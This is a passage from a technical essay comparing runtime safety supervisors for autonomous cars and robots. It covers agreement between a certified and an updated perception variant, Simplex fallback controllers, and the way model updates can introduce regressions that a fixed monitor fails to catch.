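The agreement rule looks worthwhile on these figures, since it cuts missed hazards by a factor of 100 and only doubles the false blocks. Both effects are smaller in practice because real variants share many of their mistakes. If the two variants raised all their false alarms at the same moments, the car would still have one false block every 100 seconds, but the variants would probably also miss many of the same hazards. Adding an update that closely resembles its predecessor therefore reduces availability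 only slightly, but it also provides little extra protection.

Even 100 seconds between false blocks is far too short. Limiting the car to one false block in 1,000 hours of driving would require the two variants together to wrongly block no more than one decision in 36 million.

The printed lane-change rules have a smaller downside than requiring full agreement. When both variants assess a single action and the car has no alternative, the certified variant's label determines the outcome, so the error rates are those in the first row of the table.

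The certified variant's false alarms are harder to remove. Suppose it mistakes the shadow of a particular bridge for an obstacle. The manufacturer retrains the software, and the updated variant handles the shadow correctly. But the certified variant is still running and still labels driving under the bridge unsafe, so every car on that road keeps braking there. Even if the updated variant never raised a false alarm, the certified variant would still falsely block the car once every 100 seconds. Under the agreement rule, an update can make the car more cautious immediately, but can make it less cautious only after the certified variant loses its veto.

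### Ignoring brief alarms

Engineers can reduce false blocks by making the supervisor wait, for example until three decisions in a row produce an alarm. If false alarms were independent from one decision to the next, the two variants in the example would then cause a false stop about once in 145 days of continuous driving. But the car would respond to a real hazard at least 0.2 seconds later. At 30 metres per second, it travels 6 metres in that time.

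False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though, because successive camera images are similar. Suppose the variants still block 0.2% of decisions in total, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next decision. The alarms then come in runs that average ten decisions, with a new run about every 8 minutes. Four out of five runs last long enough to pass the filter, so the car still makes a false stop about every 10 minutes.

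The filter can also suppress real alarms that flicker. If a variant has an independent 50% chance of detecting an overturned lorry in each image, it needs an average of two images to detect the lorry once but 14 to detect it three times in a row. The 12 extra images take 1.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at motorway speed travels 36 metres.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, faced a similar choice with a mobile robot that uses nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply its path bends. With five waypoints on each side, noise in the data can cause false alarms. With 30, the estimate is smoother but may miss a sudden bend. They used 30 on the physical robot to avoid false alarms.

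### When stopping is dangerous

A false block would matter less if stopping were always safe. On a motorway, the danger comes from behind. Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020), in *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a formula for the gap that one vehicle must keep behind another in the worst case. Leaving out the possibility that the rear vehicle is still accelerating, the gap $d$ must satisfy

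$$d > v_r\rho + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

where $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the front and rear vehicles, $b_f$ and $b_r$ are their braking strengths, and $\rho$ is the rear driver's reaction time.

Suppose a car and the van behind it are both travelling at 30 metres per second. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The van driver reacts after one second and brakes at 6. The van needs a gap of about 49 metres to stop in time, so at 20 metres it will hit the car. That risk may be worth taking when a lorry is lying across the lane, but braking for a false alarm creates the same risk with no benefit.

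Stahl and colleagues define safety as not being part of the legal cause of an accident. In one of their simulated races, the supervisor accepted a gap below the minimum because the race rules made the rear vehicle responsible for any crash. Under that definition, a supervisor could treat a rear-end collision after a false alarm as the other driver's fault, even if people in its own car were hurt.

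Sometimes the car cannot brake hard at all. Tyres have a limited grip, which they have to share between turning and braking. In the simple tyre model that Stahl and colleagues use, without the downforce of a race car, the limit is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + (v^2/r)^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $a$ is the braking, $v$ the speed, $r$ the radius of the bend, $\mu$ the friction of the road and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 200 metres, turning alone uses 4.5 metres per second squared. On a dry road with $\mu = 0.9$, the tyres can still brake at 7.6. On a wet road with $\mu = 0.5$, they can brake at only about 2 until the car has slowed down. An emergency action that works on a straight, dry road could make the car slide off this one.

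A sudden change of controller can also do harm without causing a collision. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a heart pacemaker with two controllers. If the heart rate jumps from 65 to 120 beats per minute when control switches between them, the patient can become dizzy.

### Switching to a simple controller

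In a Simplex architecture, the capable controller can act without another component's agreement as long as the simple controller could still take over and keep the machine safe. The number of interventions therefore depends on how close the machine comes to its limits, not on how often two complicated programs disagree.

Nesti and colleagues tested this on a pendulum that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. A small neural network balanced the pendulum, with a conventional controller in reserve. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum. The index is 0 at the balance point, and the researchers scaled it so that the conventional controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state below 1. When somebody pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the conventional controller,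 which restored the balance.

One bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor's next check. The monitor could guard against this by predicting where each command will take the pendulum, but Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out to save computing time. They argued that their estimate of the recoverable region was conservative enough, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

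Jäger and colleagues did include a prediction, and their results show how much it can matter. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. To create dangerous situations, they reversed the main controller's steering commands. The monitor predicted where the robot would be a moment later and switched to a verified path-following controller if recovery from there was no longer certain. The researchers tried two settings of this fallback controller and also let the monitor choose between them.

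In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The physical robot had much less margin for error. The table shows its results over the nine combinations of three bends and three fallback arrangements.

| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path | Combinations that broke the 1-metre limit |
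|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The proof was valid for the equations, but they left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A longer look-ahead makes up for this by switching earlier, but it also takes control from the main controller more often than the theory requires. The researchers found the right value by trial, so the robot's safety depends partly on testing. Both failures at 0.5 seconds occurred when the monitor could choose between two fallback settings, which suggests that adding fallbacks can also add ways to fail.

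In a more realistic test, a neural network that had learned from a human operator drove the robot along an urban track. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Excluding the start and finish, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

### Speed limits before a full stop

In their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues had a small four-wheeled rover drive along a corridor. There is no formula for danger in a corridor with unexpected obstacles, as there is for a pendulum, so the researchers defined three zones around the rover and used a laser sensor to detect obstacles in them. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second, and one in the inner zone stops it.

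The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, which triggered a stop within the laser's 0.1-second cycle. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the speed commands from the neural network. The rover swerved more than usual, but the outer zones slowed it down and it reached the end of the corridor without a stop or a collision.

This design also has to balance false blocks against missed hazards. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small to prevent the rover from stopping for the walls. They considered this safe because the network normally drives at no more than 1 metre per second, although the rover can reach about 3.

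### Giving control back

Once the simple controller has dealt with the danger, a person or an automatic rule must decide when the capable controller may take over again. If the monitor used the same threshold for switching in both directions, a machine near it could switch back and forth many times a second. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out motors and valves and makes the ride jerky. It can also make a machine unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own, because neither runs long enough to finish its correction.

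The usual remedy for rapid switching back and forth is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold for the return. The pendulum's monitor switches to the conventional controller when the instability index reaches 1 and switches back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Another option is to require a minimum time in the safe mode.

Jäger and colleagues tried several thresholds for returning control in simulation and found no systematic difference. Their monitor took control away at the edge of the large region from which the fallback could recover and returned it only inside a much smaller region around the path, so the gap between the two conditions was already wide. Hysteresis probably matters more where this gap is narrower.

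On the rover, an operator instead has to acknowledge a full stop before the neural network can drive again. This is reasonable for one rover in a laboratory, but a fleet of cars with a false stop every few minutes would need a great many operators.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023), an earlier design, treats the return from the safety controller as a planning problem. A simulated car uses a model trained on past drives to switch quickly to its safety controller. Before switching back, it simulates possible futures, including changes in weather and traffic and sensor failures. The calculation subtracts points for repeated switching, and fixed rules forbid switching back at junctions and roundabouts or during a lane change.

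Luo and colleagues compared this planner with a version that considered only the immediate benefit of switching back. On four tracks without sensor failures, planning reduced the average number of returns per run from 4.5 to 2.4, 1.5 to 0.7, 4.7 to 3.0 and 2.4 to 1.5. The planner took 0.94 seconds on average to decide, which would be far too slow for avoiding a collision but does little harm while the safety controller is driving.

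The experiment also shows that a designated safety controller can fail. The simulator's own autopilot, which filled that role, failed to finish several runs on one of the tracks. A formal Simplex guarantee requires proof that the fallback can recover the machine, and this autopilot had no such proof.

### A simple fallback for perception

All these monitors need a trustworthy measurement of danger, which a car with faulty perception lacks. A design called Perception Simplex gets one from a conventional program that looks for obstacles in laser data. Its designers worked out how tall an object must be for the program to be guaranteed to detect it at a given distance, and used this to derive a maximum safe speed. For example, if the program could guarantee detection only within 40 metres, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared would have to stay below about 25 metres per second, ignoring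 reaction time.

Perception Simplex stops the car when the learned perception misses an obstacle that the laser program has found. It cannot tell which lane the obstacle is in, so it also stops for objects that the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these false stops by letting the safety program use the lane markings that the learned software detects. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

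They compared the designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. In every run, they made the learned software behave as if it had not detected the obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
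| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both Simplex designs prevented every collision. But when there was a harmless obstacle beside the lane, Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine out of ten runs, and the newer design stopped it in three. The learned software was faster partly because it drove above the speed at which the laser program could guarantee a stop.

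These figures are the clearest evidence here of the downside of false blocks, but they don't show how often false blocks would happen on real roads, because the researchers placed an obstacle close to the lane in every run. There was also no other traffic, so nothing could hit the car from behind when it stopped.

The improvement depends on correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues assume this, arguing that a car with faulty lane detection would be in danger anyway because it might drift into oncoming traffic. They prove that using the lane markings does not weaken the guarantee when only obstacle detection fails. If both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. For instance, if each fault had a 50% chance of affecting whatever depends on it, the chance of a system failure would be 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the new design and 75% with the learned software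 alone.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. In the experiment, one neural network produced both the obstacle detections and the lane markings from the same sensor data, so heavy rain or low sun could easily spoil both. The proof covers faults that spread from one function to another, but two functions can also fail together from a shared cause.

Bansal and colleagues also tested a design in which the safety program, before braking, sends the obstacle's location to the planning software and requests a new route around it. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane. This worked only when the planner began to change lanes before the car had to brake. Both designs assume that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues say the guarantee still holds for vehicles moving away from the car, as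 on a motorway with separate carriageways, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Checking the planned path

Stahl and colleagues designed their supervisor for vehicles whose software changes often, so of these designs it is the most similar to the update scheme, but it runs only one version of the planning software. The supervisor checks each planned path against fixed rules that don't depend on how the planner works, so the manufacturer can replace the planner without changing the supervisor.

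At every time step, the planner must deliver two paths, one for continuing to drive and an emergency path that brings the vehicle safely to a halt. The supervisor checks that both avoid obstacles, keep the required distance from other vehicles, stay within the limits of the tyres' grip and the vehicle, start at the vehicle's current position, and follow the traffic or race rules. If either path fails, the vehicle follows the emergency path from the previous time step, which has already passed these checks.

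Unlike the supervisor with the printed lane-change rules, this one checks the emergency action in advance. The vehicle moves on to a new driving path only if it also has a checked way to stop. In the wet bend described above, the supervisor would reject an emergency path with hard braking before the car needed it.

Stahl and colleagues tested the idea with an autonomous race car. In 32 simulated critical scenarios, including one in which another car cut in after overtaking, the supervisor raised the alarm within the period they had defined as acceptable. It raised no alarms on recordings from a real race car that had driven without incident. The researchers acknowledge that they set generous limits for when an alarm counted as correct, which weakens the first result. The recordings are too limited to give a useful estimate of the false-block rate on public roads.

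The supervisor assumes that the perception software reports every object correctly. This assumption was easier to defend in the race, where the cars could send each other their positions, than it is on a motorway, where an overturned lorry may send nothing. The design therefore suits frequent updates to the planning software, but a faulty update to the perception software would give the planner and the supervisor the same false description of the road.

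### Mixing two controllers

Blending the two controllers' commands is another way to avoid abrupt switching. Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues tried this on a small remote-controlled car in *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots* (2019). A neural network and a conventional lane-detection program each proposed a steering angle. In the simpler version, the car used the network's angle if the two were close, and otherwise a mixture of 80% network and 20% lane detection. In the second version, the car learned to adjust those percentages and its speed.

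The car left the track 40% less often with fixed weights than with the network alone, and 60% less often with learned weights. This was partly because neither controller was reliably safer. The network did better on straight sections and the lane-detection program did better in bends, so a standard Simplex switch had no proper fallback.

But blending is a poor choice for avoiding obstacles. If one controller steers left around a lorry and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the car straight into it. In their follow-up work on the same car, Ramakrishna and colleagues limit the method to rules that a machine may briefly break, such as staying inside the lines of an indoor track. Jäger and colleagues add that a blended controller is hard to prove safe, because it can behave in ways that neither controller would on its own.

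### Computing load and isolation

The agreement rule needs a complete result from both variants at every time step, which roughly doubles the computing work for two perception networks of similar size. The supervisor must also wait for the slower variant. If a late result counts as a block, each variant's missed deadlines add to its false-block rate. Running both networks on the same graphics processor makes this worse because networks competing for shared hardware have less predictable response times, as Nesti and colleagues note.

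Extra computing can make a machine less safe, as it did with the small car. The car's control cycle took 80 milliseconds with one controller and 130 with blended controllers. To get round the bends, the car had to make each steering decision within 9 centimetres of travel, so the longer cycle lowered its maximum safe speed from about 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second. Its computer, a Raspberry Pi, also overheated. The researchers moved some of the work to other computers over a wireless link, but this added more delay and the car had to slow down further.

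Luo and colleagues saved computing power by running only one controller at a time. Before a switch, the idle controller ran in shadow mode until it had caught up with the car's state. The agreement rule doesn't allow this approach, and it is doubtful for an emergency fallback, which has to be ready at once.

A simple fallback needs much less computation at run time. On the robot built by Jäger and colleagues, a safety decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. Most of the computation happened in advance, when a laptop spent about 100 minutes verifying each setting of the fallback controller.

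The fallback also has to keep working if the main software crashes. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones, each with its own processor cores and memory. The pendulum's safety functions needed one core out of four, and the rover's needed two. Passing data between the two sides took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of the rover's measurements.

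Separation complicated the design. The researchers had to assign each of the rover's ports, for the laser, motors, camera and network connection, to one side or the other, which took several attempts. On the pendulum, the full exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of each 4-millisecond period, measured over 10,000 cycles. If the network's output is late, the monitor can switch to the conventional controller, so a delay reduces performance but not safety. A system that requires two variants to agree has no such fallback unless someone builds one.

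### Which arrangement suits which task

The choice depends mostly on what the machine can safely do when the supervisor blocks an action. Requiring agreement is attractive when blocking an action does little harm. This is often true of a lane change, because the car can usually stay in its lane. With one false block every 50 seconds, the driver would wait a moment longer to overtake. If the same rule governed the decision to keep driving in the current lane, the car would stop every 50 seconds.

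| Task | Most suitable arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or steering a machine whose state sensors measure directly | Simplex with a verified controller | The real machine may differ from the model |
| Slow robot that can stop almost anywhere | Laser check with speed limits and a stop | False stops in narrow spaces |
| Frequent updates to a car's planning software | Supervisor that checks driving and emergency paths | Depends on correct perception |
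| Optional manoeuvre, such as overtaking | Agreement between two variants | Double computing load, shared mistakes |
| Driving on in a motorway lane with updated perception | Certified veto with a separate laser check | False alarms from the certified variant and the laser |

The last row is the hardest because the car has no simple action that is always safe. Requiring the variants to agree would cause too many stops, and Perception Simplex showed that a laser program that can only stop the car has the same problem. A graded response would probably help more than a cleverer voting rule. If only one source reports an obstacle and it is still far away, the supervisor could release the accelerator and wait for the next few measurements, braking hard only when the remaining distance left no time to wait. A false alarm would then usually slow the car only a little, and the car would still stop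 for a real lorry, provided that at least one source detected it early enough.

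## Can a better model make the whole system less safe?

Software that nobody fully trusts needs another component, such as a laser check, a simple controller or the certified variant, to catch its mistakes. An update changes which mistakes the software makes. The new version can therefore make fewer mistakes than the old one and still cause more accidents, if more of them get past the other component.

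Let $e$ be the rate at which the software makes dangerous errors, and let $c$ be the share of these errors that a monitor catches in time, which engineers call its coverage. The rate of unhandled errors is then

$$e(1-c).$$

Suppose the old version makes one dangerous error in 1,000 decisions and the monitor catches 90% of them. That leaves one unhandled error in 10,000 decisions. Further training halves the error rate to one in 2,000, but the monitor catches only 70% of the remaining errors, so unhandled errors rise to 1.5 in 10,000 decisions. The updated system would be safer than the old one only if the monitor caught more than 80% of the remaining errors.

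The monitor's coverage can fall because training may remove mainly the errors that are easy to catch. A car that has learned to brake for stationary vehicles straight ahead no longer needs a monitor for them. The remaining errors may involve cyclists who appear from behind a van, which leaves even a perfect monitor little time to brake.

The car becomes less safe because the update adds dangerous errors that the monitor can't catch, not because it removes easy ones. In a million decisions, the old version makes 1,000 errors and the monitor misses 100 of them. The new version makes 500 errors and the monitor misses 150. If both versions face the same situations, at least 50 of those 150 errors must be new.

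### A learned driver with a fixed monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. A separate monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used conventional software and a laser sensor to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if a collision was close.

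Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. The researchers first ran each trip with the monitor off until the car reached its destination or crashed. They then replayed the recorded driving with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the monitor would have been credited with preventing a crash it had not detected.

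The table compares C2 with C5, the two best controllers. The first figure in each pair is for C2 and the second for C5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Share of crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| 60 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
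| 30 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| 60 pedestrians, 30 vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every traffic level, but with the monitor on, the car crashed more often with C5 than with C2. In the third row, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. An assessor who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it still applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

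The monitored car's safety rose and fell across the stages. With the monitor, C5 was safer than C1 at every traffic level, and also safer than C4. A team that compared C5 only with C4 would have seen an improvement and missed that C2 was safer than both. The step from C3 to C4 with extra pedestrians was the only one between neighbouring stages where the controller improved while the monitored car became less safe. With extra vehicles, the controller crashed slightly more often after that step and the monitored car slightly less often.

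The published rates have no error margins, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The 4% increase in the first row is too small to mean much. The fall in coverage from C2 to C5 is more convincing because it is large at all four levels.

The simulated car was also far too unsafe for real roads. Without the monitor, even C5 crashed about every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic. Under the replay method, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's steps, each a tenth of a second long. At 0.8%, a false alarm occurs every 12.5 seconds on average, and a real car that braked that often would soon be hit from behind. With extra vehicles on the road, the false-alarm rate doubled between C1 and C5, so training can also change how often the monitor raises false alarms.

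Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They suggest repeating the experiment with better-trained controllers and several training runs, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

More recent experiments have changed other parts of a system without changing its monitor. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a safety shield prevented collisions at first, but collisions occurred after the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker. Updating the shield's assumptions eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

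*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a robot will fail. After the robot switched tasks, a frozen monitor scored 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor that kept learning did no better in the first ten runs after the switch, but reached 0.71 in runs 21 to 30. If learned monitors in cars behave similarly, protection will be weakest just after a change. Neither experiment put a new model version under an old monitor, so both support the result of Terrosi and colleagues only indirectly.

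### Inputs that the old version got right

The new errors that make this effect possible are common in learned models. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term "negative flips" for inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Software engineers call any loss of previously correct behavior a regression.

In one experiment, they replaced a small image-recognition network with a larger one. The error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the test images were regressions. The larger network must therefore have corrected 9.28% of the images:

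$$30.24 - 9.28 + 4.89 = 25.85.$$

For every two mistakes that the update fixed, it introduced about one new one. The average accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

Ordinary training causes regressions because it reduces the average error without regard to which images the old network got right. Two networks with the same design and training images, but different random starting weights, both recognised 78.3% of the images but differed on 10.4% of them. Starting from the old network's weights did not prevent regressions. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found more regressions where the new version was only slightly better than the old.

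Regressions also occur in object detection, even when nobody retrains the network. A detector produces many candidate boxes, and a later step selects which to report. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, changed only that step. On 319 crowded images, the new version found 430 people whom the original had missed, but missed 110 whom the original had found. Two of the new selection methods found almost the same number of people, 6,004 and 6,002, but each found about 150 whom the other missed.

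Standard tests can miss some regressions. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updated models that still classify an ordinary image correctly but, unlike the old model, can be fooled by deliberate changes to that image.

A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo may be an example from public roads. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their warning signals on. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, 5 November. The starting date suggests that an update introduced the fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the software had prioritized not obstructing other vehicles over waiting for the bus, so the fault was in decision-making rather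 than perception.

If earlier releases did wait for buses, one of them running in parallel might have vetoed the move. The correction may not have worked either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began investigating the correction in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it.

### When other software depends on the old model

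An update can also make a car drive worse without adding perception errors. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a car's perception network from different random starting weights and connected it to the unchanged driving software. The new network was about as accurate as the original, but the driving score in a simulated right turn into dense traffic fell from 98.58 to 34.91. The driving software had been trained on the original network's internal signals, and the new network encoded the same scene differently. Adding a small trained adapter between the new network and the driving software restored the score to 98.51.

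The lane-change scheme should be less vulnerable to this because its variants report named facts, such as a distance or a speed, which mean the same in every version. But other software may still rely on quirks of the old model's output. Suppose the old perception software always reports lorries 3 metres too close, and engineers have tuned the braking to compensate. A new version that reports the correct distance would make the car brake 3 metres later.

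### What a certified variant catches

The certified variant catches the update's regressions if engineers count them relative to the certified variant, but it doesn't catch errors that both variants make. This is true under both the agreement rule and the certified veto.

The formula for monitored errors applies here if the certified variant is treated as the monitor. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, the new network was wrong on 25.85% of images. The old network was right on 19% of those (4.89% of all images), which is its coverage. Both networks were wrong on the remaining 20.96% of all images. They could still disagree on some of these by choosing different wrong answers, but they would rarely disagree when both miss the same lorry.

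This makes methods for reducing regressions less attractive. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation penalises the new network for departing from the old one's output, with extra weight on images that the old one classified correctly. Another method replaces each version with an ensemble, in this case 16 networks whose outputs are averaged. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add new categories, as a manufacturer might do for overturned lorries. Its training method preserves the gap between the score of a correct old category and that of its nearest rival. It also copies correct answers from both the old network and a separately trained new one.

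The table's last column is the new version's error rate minus its regressions. The figures from Ricci and colleagues cover only the old categories.

| Experiment | Update method | New version wrong | Regressions | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% | 20.96% |
| Yan and colleagues | Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% | 23.42% |
| Yan and colleagues | Ensembles of 16 networks | 22.20% | 1.64% | 20.56% |
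| Ricci and colleagues | Ordinary training | 28.40% | 9.15% | 19.25% |
| Ricci and colleagues | Margin-preserving training | 24.68% | 6.09% | 18.59% |

Focal distillation removed about 40% of the regressions, but it also made the new network repeat more of the old one's mistakes. That may be a good tradeoff when the new network replaces the old one, but it is a bad one when both run under the agreement rule, because the old variant would have caught the regressions anyway and cannot catch the shared mistakes. The variants would also disagree less often, which could be mistaken for evidence of safety. The newer method and the ensembles both avoided this problem in the experiment shown, but an ensemble needs 16 times the computing power.

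### Two updates, one certified variant

An update that misses fewer hazards on its own can still make the pair of variants less safe. Suppose the certified variant misses 100 of 10,000 recorded hazards. A first update misses 80, including 40 that the certified variant also misses. A second update misses only 60, but the certified variant also misses 55 of them. Under the agreement rule, the pair misses only the hazards that both variants miss, so it misses 40 with the first update and 55 with the second.

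The damage is limited because, on the same hazards, a pair under the agreement rule can never miss more than the certified variant misses alone, which is 100 here. The certified veto has the same limit as long as the certified variant labels every action. The monitor in the CARLA experiment did not provide this limit, because it was not meant to drive the car by itself and had no acceptable safety record of its own.

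The hazards change on the road because the updated variant's choices determine where the car goes. If it judges gaps more accurately, it may change lanes in denser traffic than the certified variant did. The certified variant then has to label actions in situations that were rare in its approval tests, and it may miss more than the expected 100 in 10,000. The approved veto can therefore catch a smaller share of hazards even though its software has not changed.

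The veto also gives little protection against unnecessary caution. If an update causes false obstacle detections, the updated variant may suggest hard braking on a clear motorway. The certified variant blocks this only if it classifies braking as unsafe, for instance because it has detected a van close behind.

Some language-model researchers have tried to use the old version more selectively. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old model running and choose between the two outputs for each input. These methods need to detect regressions as they happen. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several possible signs, including the new model's confidence and how far its output differed from the old model's. The most useful sign varied with the task and the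 update. If perception models behave similarly, a supervisor can't rely on one fixed test to decide which variant is right, and blocking the disputed action remains safer where the system can stop or wait.

### Testing the pair again

Promoting the updated variant to certified changes the pair even if no new software arrives. Suppose version 2 has a few undetected regressions, which version 1 has been blocking. Once version 2 replaces version 1 in the car as the certified variant, nothing blocks them. If version 3's training starts from version 2's weights, it will probably inherit some of these regressions, and the new pair will share errors that the old pair caught. Keeping version 1's correct answers as a permanent set of tests would expose some of these errors before version 2 replaces it.

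Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the safety of the complete system after every change to its learned component. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) extends this to changes in the monitor or backup controller, and calls for checking detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible together. It also warns against raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions, because this can hide a decline in safety.

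A manufacturer could first run both parallel variants on the same recorded hazards and count how many they both miss. This takes fairly little work, but the recordings contain only situations that earlier software or a human driver steered the car into. The manufacturer would also have to let the updated variant drive in simulation, with the certified variant and supervisor running, and count collisions and emergency actions. Testing each part once and multiplying the results would take much less work, but in the CARLA experiment that shortcut underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

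## When may the updated variant take over?

The certified variant can veto the updated variant until someone promotes the update. The 2021 criterion for promotion is a long enough run without a discrepancy between the two. When an update corrects its predecessor's mistakes, the corrections count as discrepancies and delay its promotion. The 2020 proposal set a looser condition, sufficient evidence of correct behaviour.

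### Sorting the disagreements

The update in the earlier example corrects mistakes on 0.6% of inputs and introduces new ones on 0.2%, which lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.6%. For simplicity, each input poses a single yes-or-no question, whether the lane ahead is clear, so one variant is right whenever the two disagree.

| Certified variant | Updated variant | Share of inputs | Visible in a comparison? |
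|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 98.8% | No |
| Wrong | Right | 0.6% | Yes, as a disagreement |
| Right | Wrong | 0.2% | Yes, as a disagreement |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.4% | No |

These variants disagree on 0.8% of inputs, which at ten decisions a second means once every 12.5 seconds on average. The updated variant makes 40% fewer mistakes, but it would fail a trial that allowed no disagreements, while an exact copy of the certified variant would pass however long the trial ran.

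A better test would count the disagreements in which the updated variant was wrong. Inputs on which both variants are wrong add equally to both failure rates, so reviewers can show that the update is an improvement without finding those inputs. They only need to check that, among the disagreements, the update corrected more mistakes than it introduced. To show that the updated variant is safe enough, they also need a trustworthy failure rate for the certified variant.

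Even the disagreements are too many to review by hand. 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day would produce about 23 million of them daily. Many will come from long runs of nearly identical images, and others can be settled automatically using later parts of the recordings, when the car is closer and the lane is easier to measure. People could then review the remaining cases and any in which a mistake would have been dangerous.

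The log must also record what kind of mistake each variant made. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. Some service logs record that such a monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They found that claims based on these logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to interpret the logs cautiously.

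The corrected fault needs its own test. If the updated variant detects 59 different overturned lorries without a miss, a tester can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such lorries. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 lorries. If a car met one every 20 years on average, a fleet of 10,000 cars would meet 299 in about seven months. The manufacturer would have to find these encounters through accident reports or drivers' emergency braking, because comparing the variants' outputs does not help when both miss the lorry.

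### Settling a disagreement on the road

The supervisor must judge which variant is right while the car is moving, whereas reviewers can take weeks. The 2020 proposal describes two methods for attempting this, component analysis and micro-experiments.

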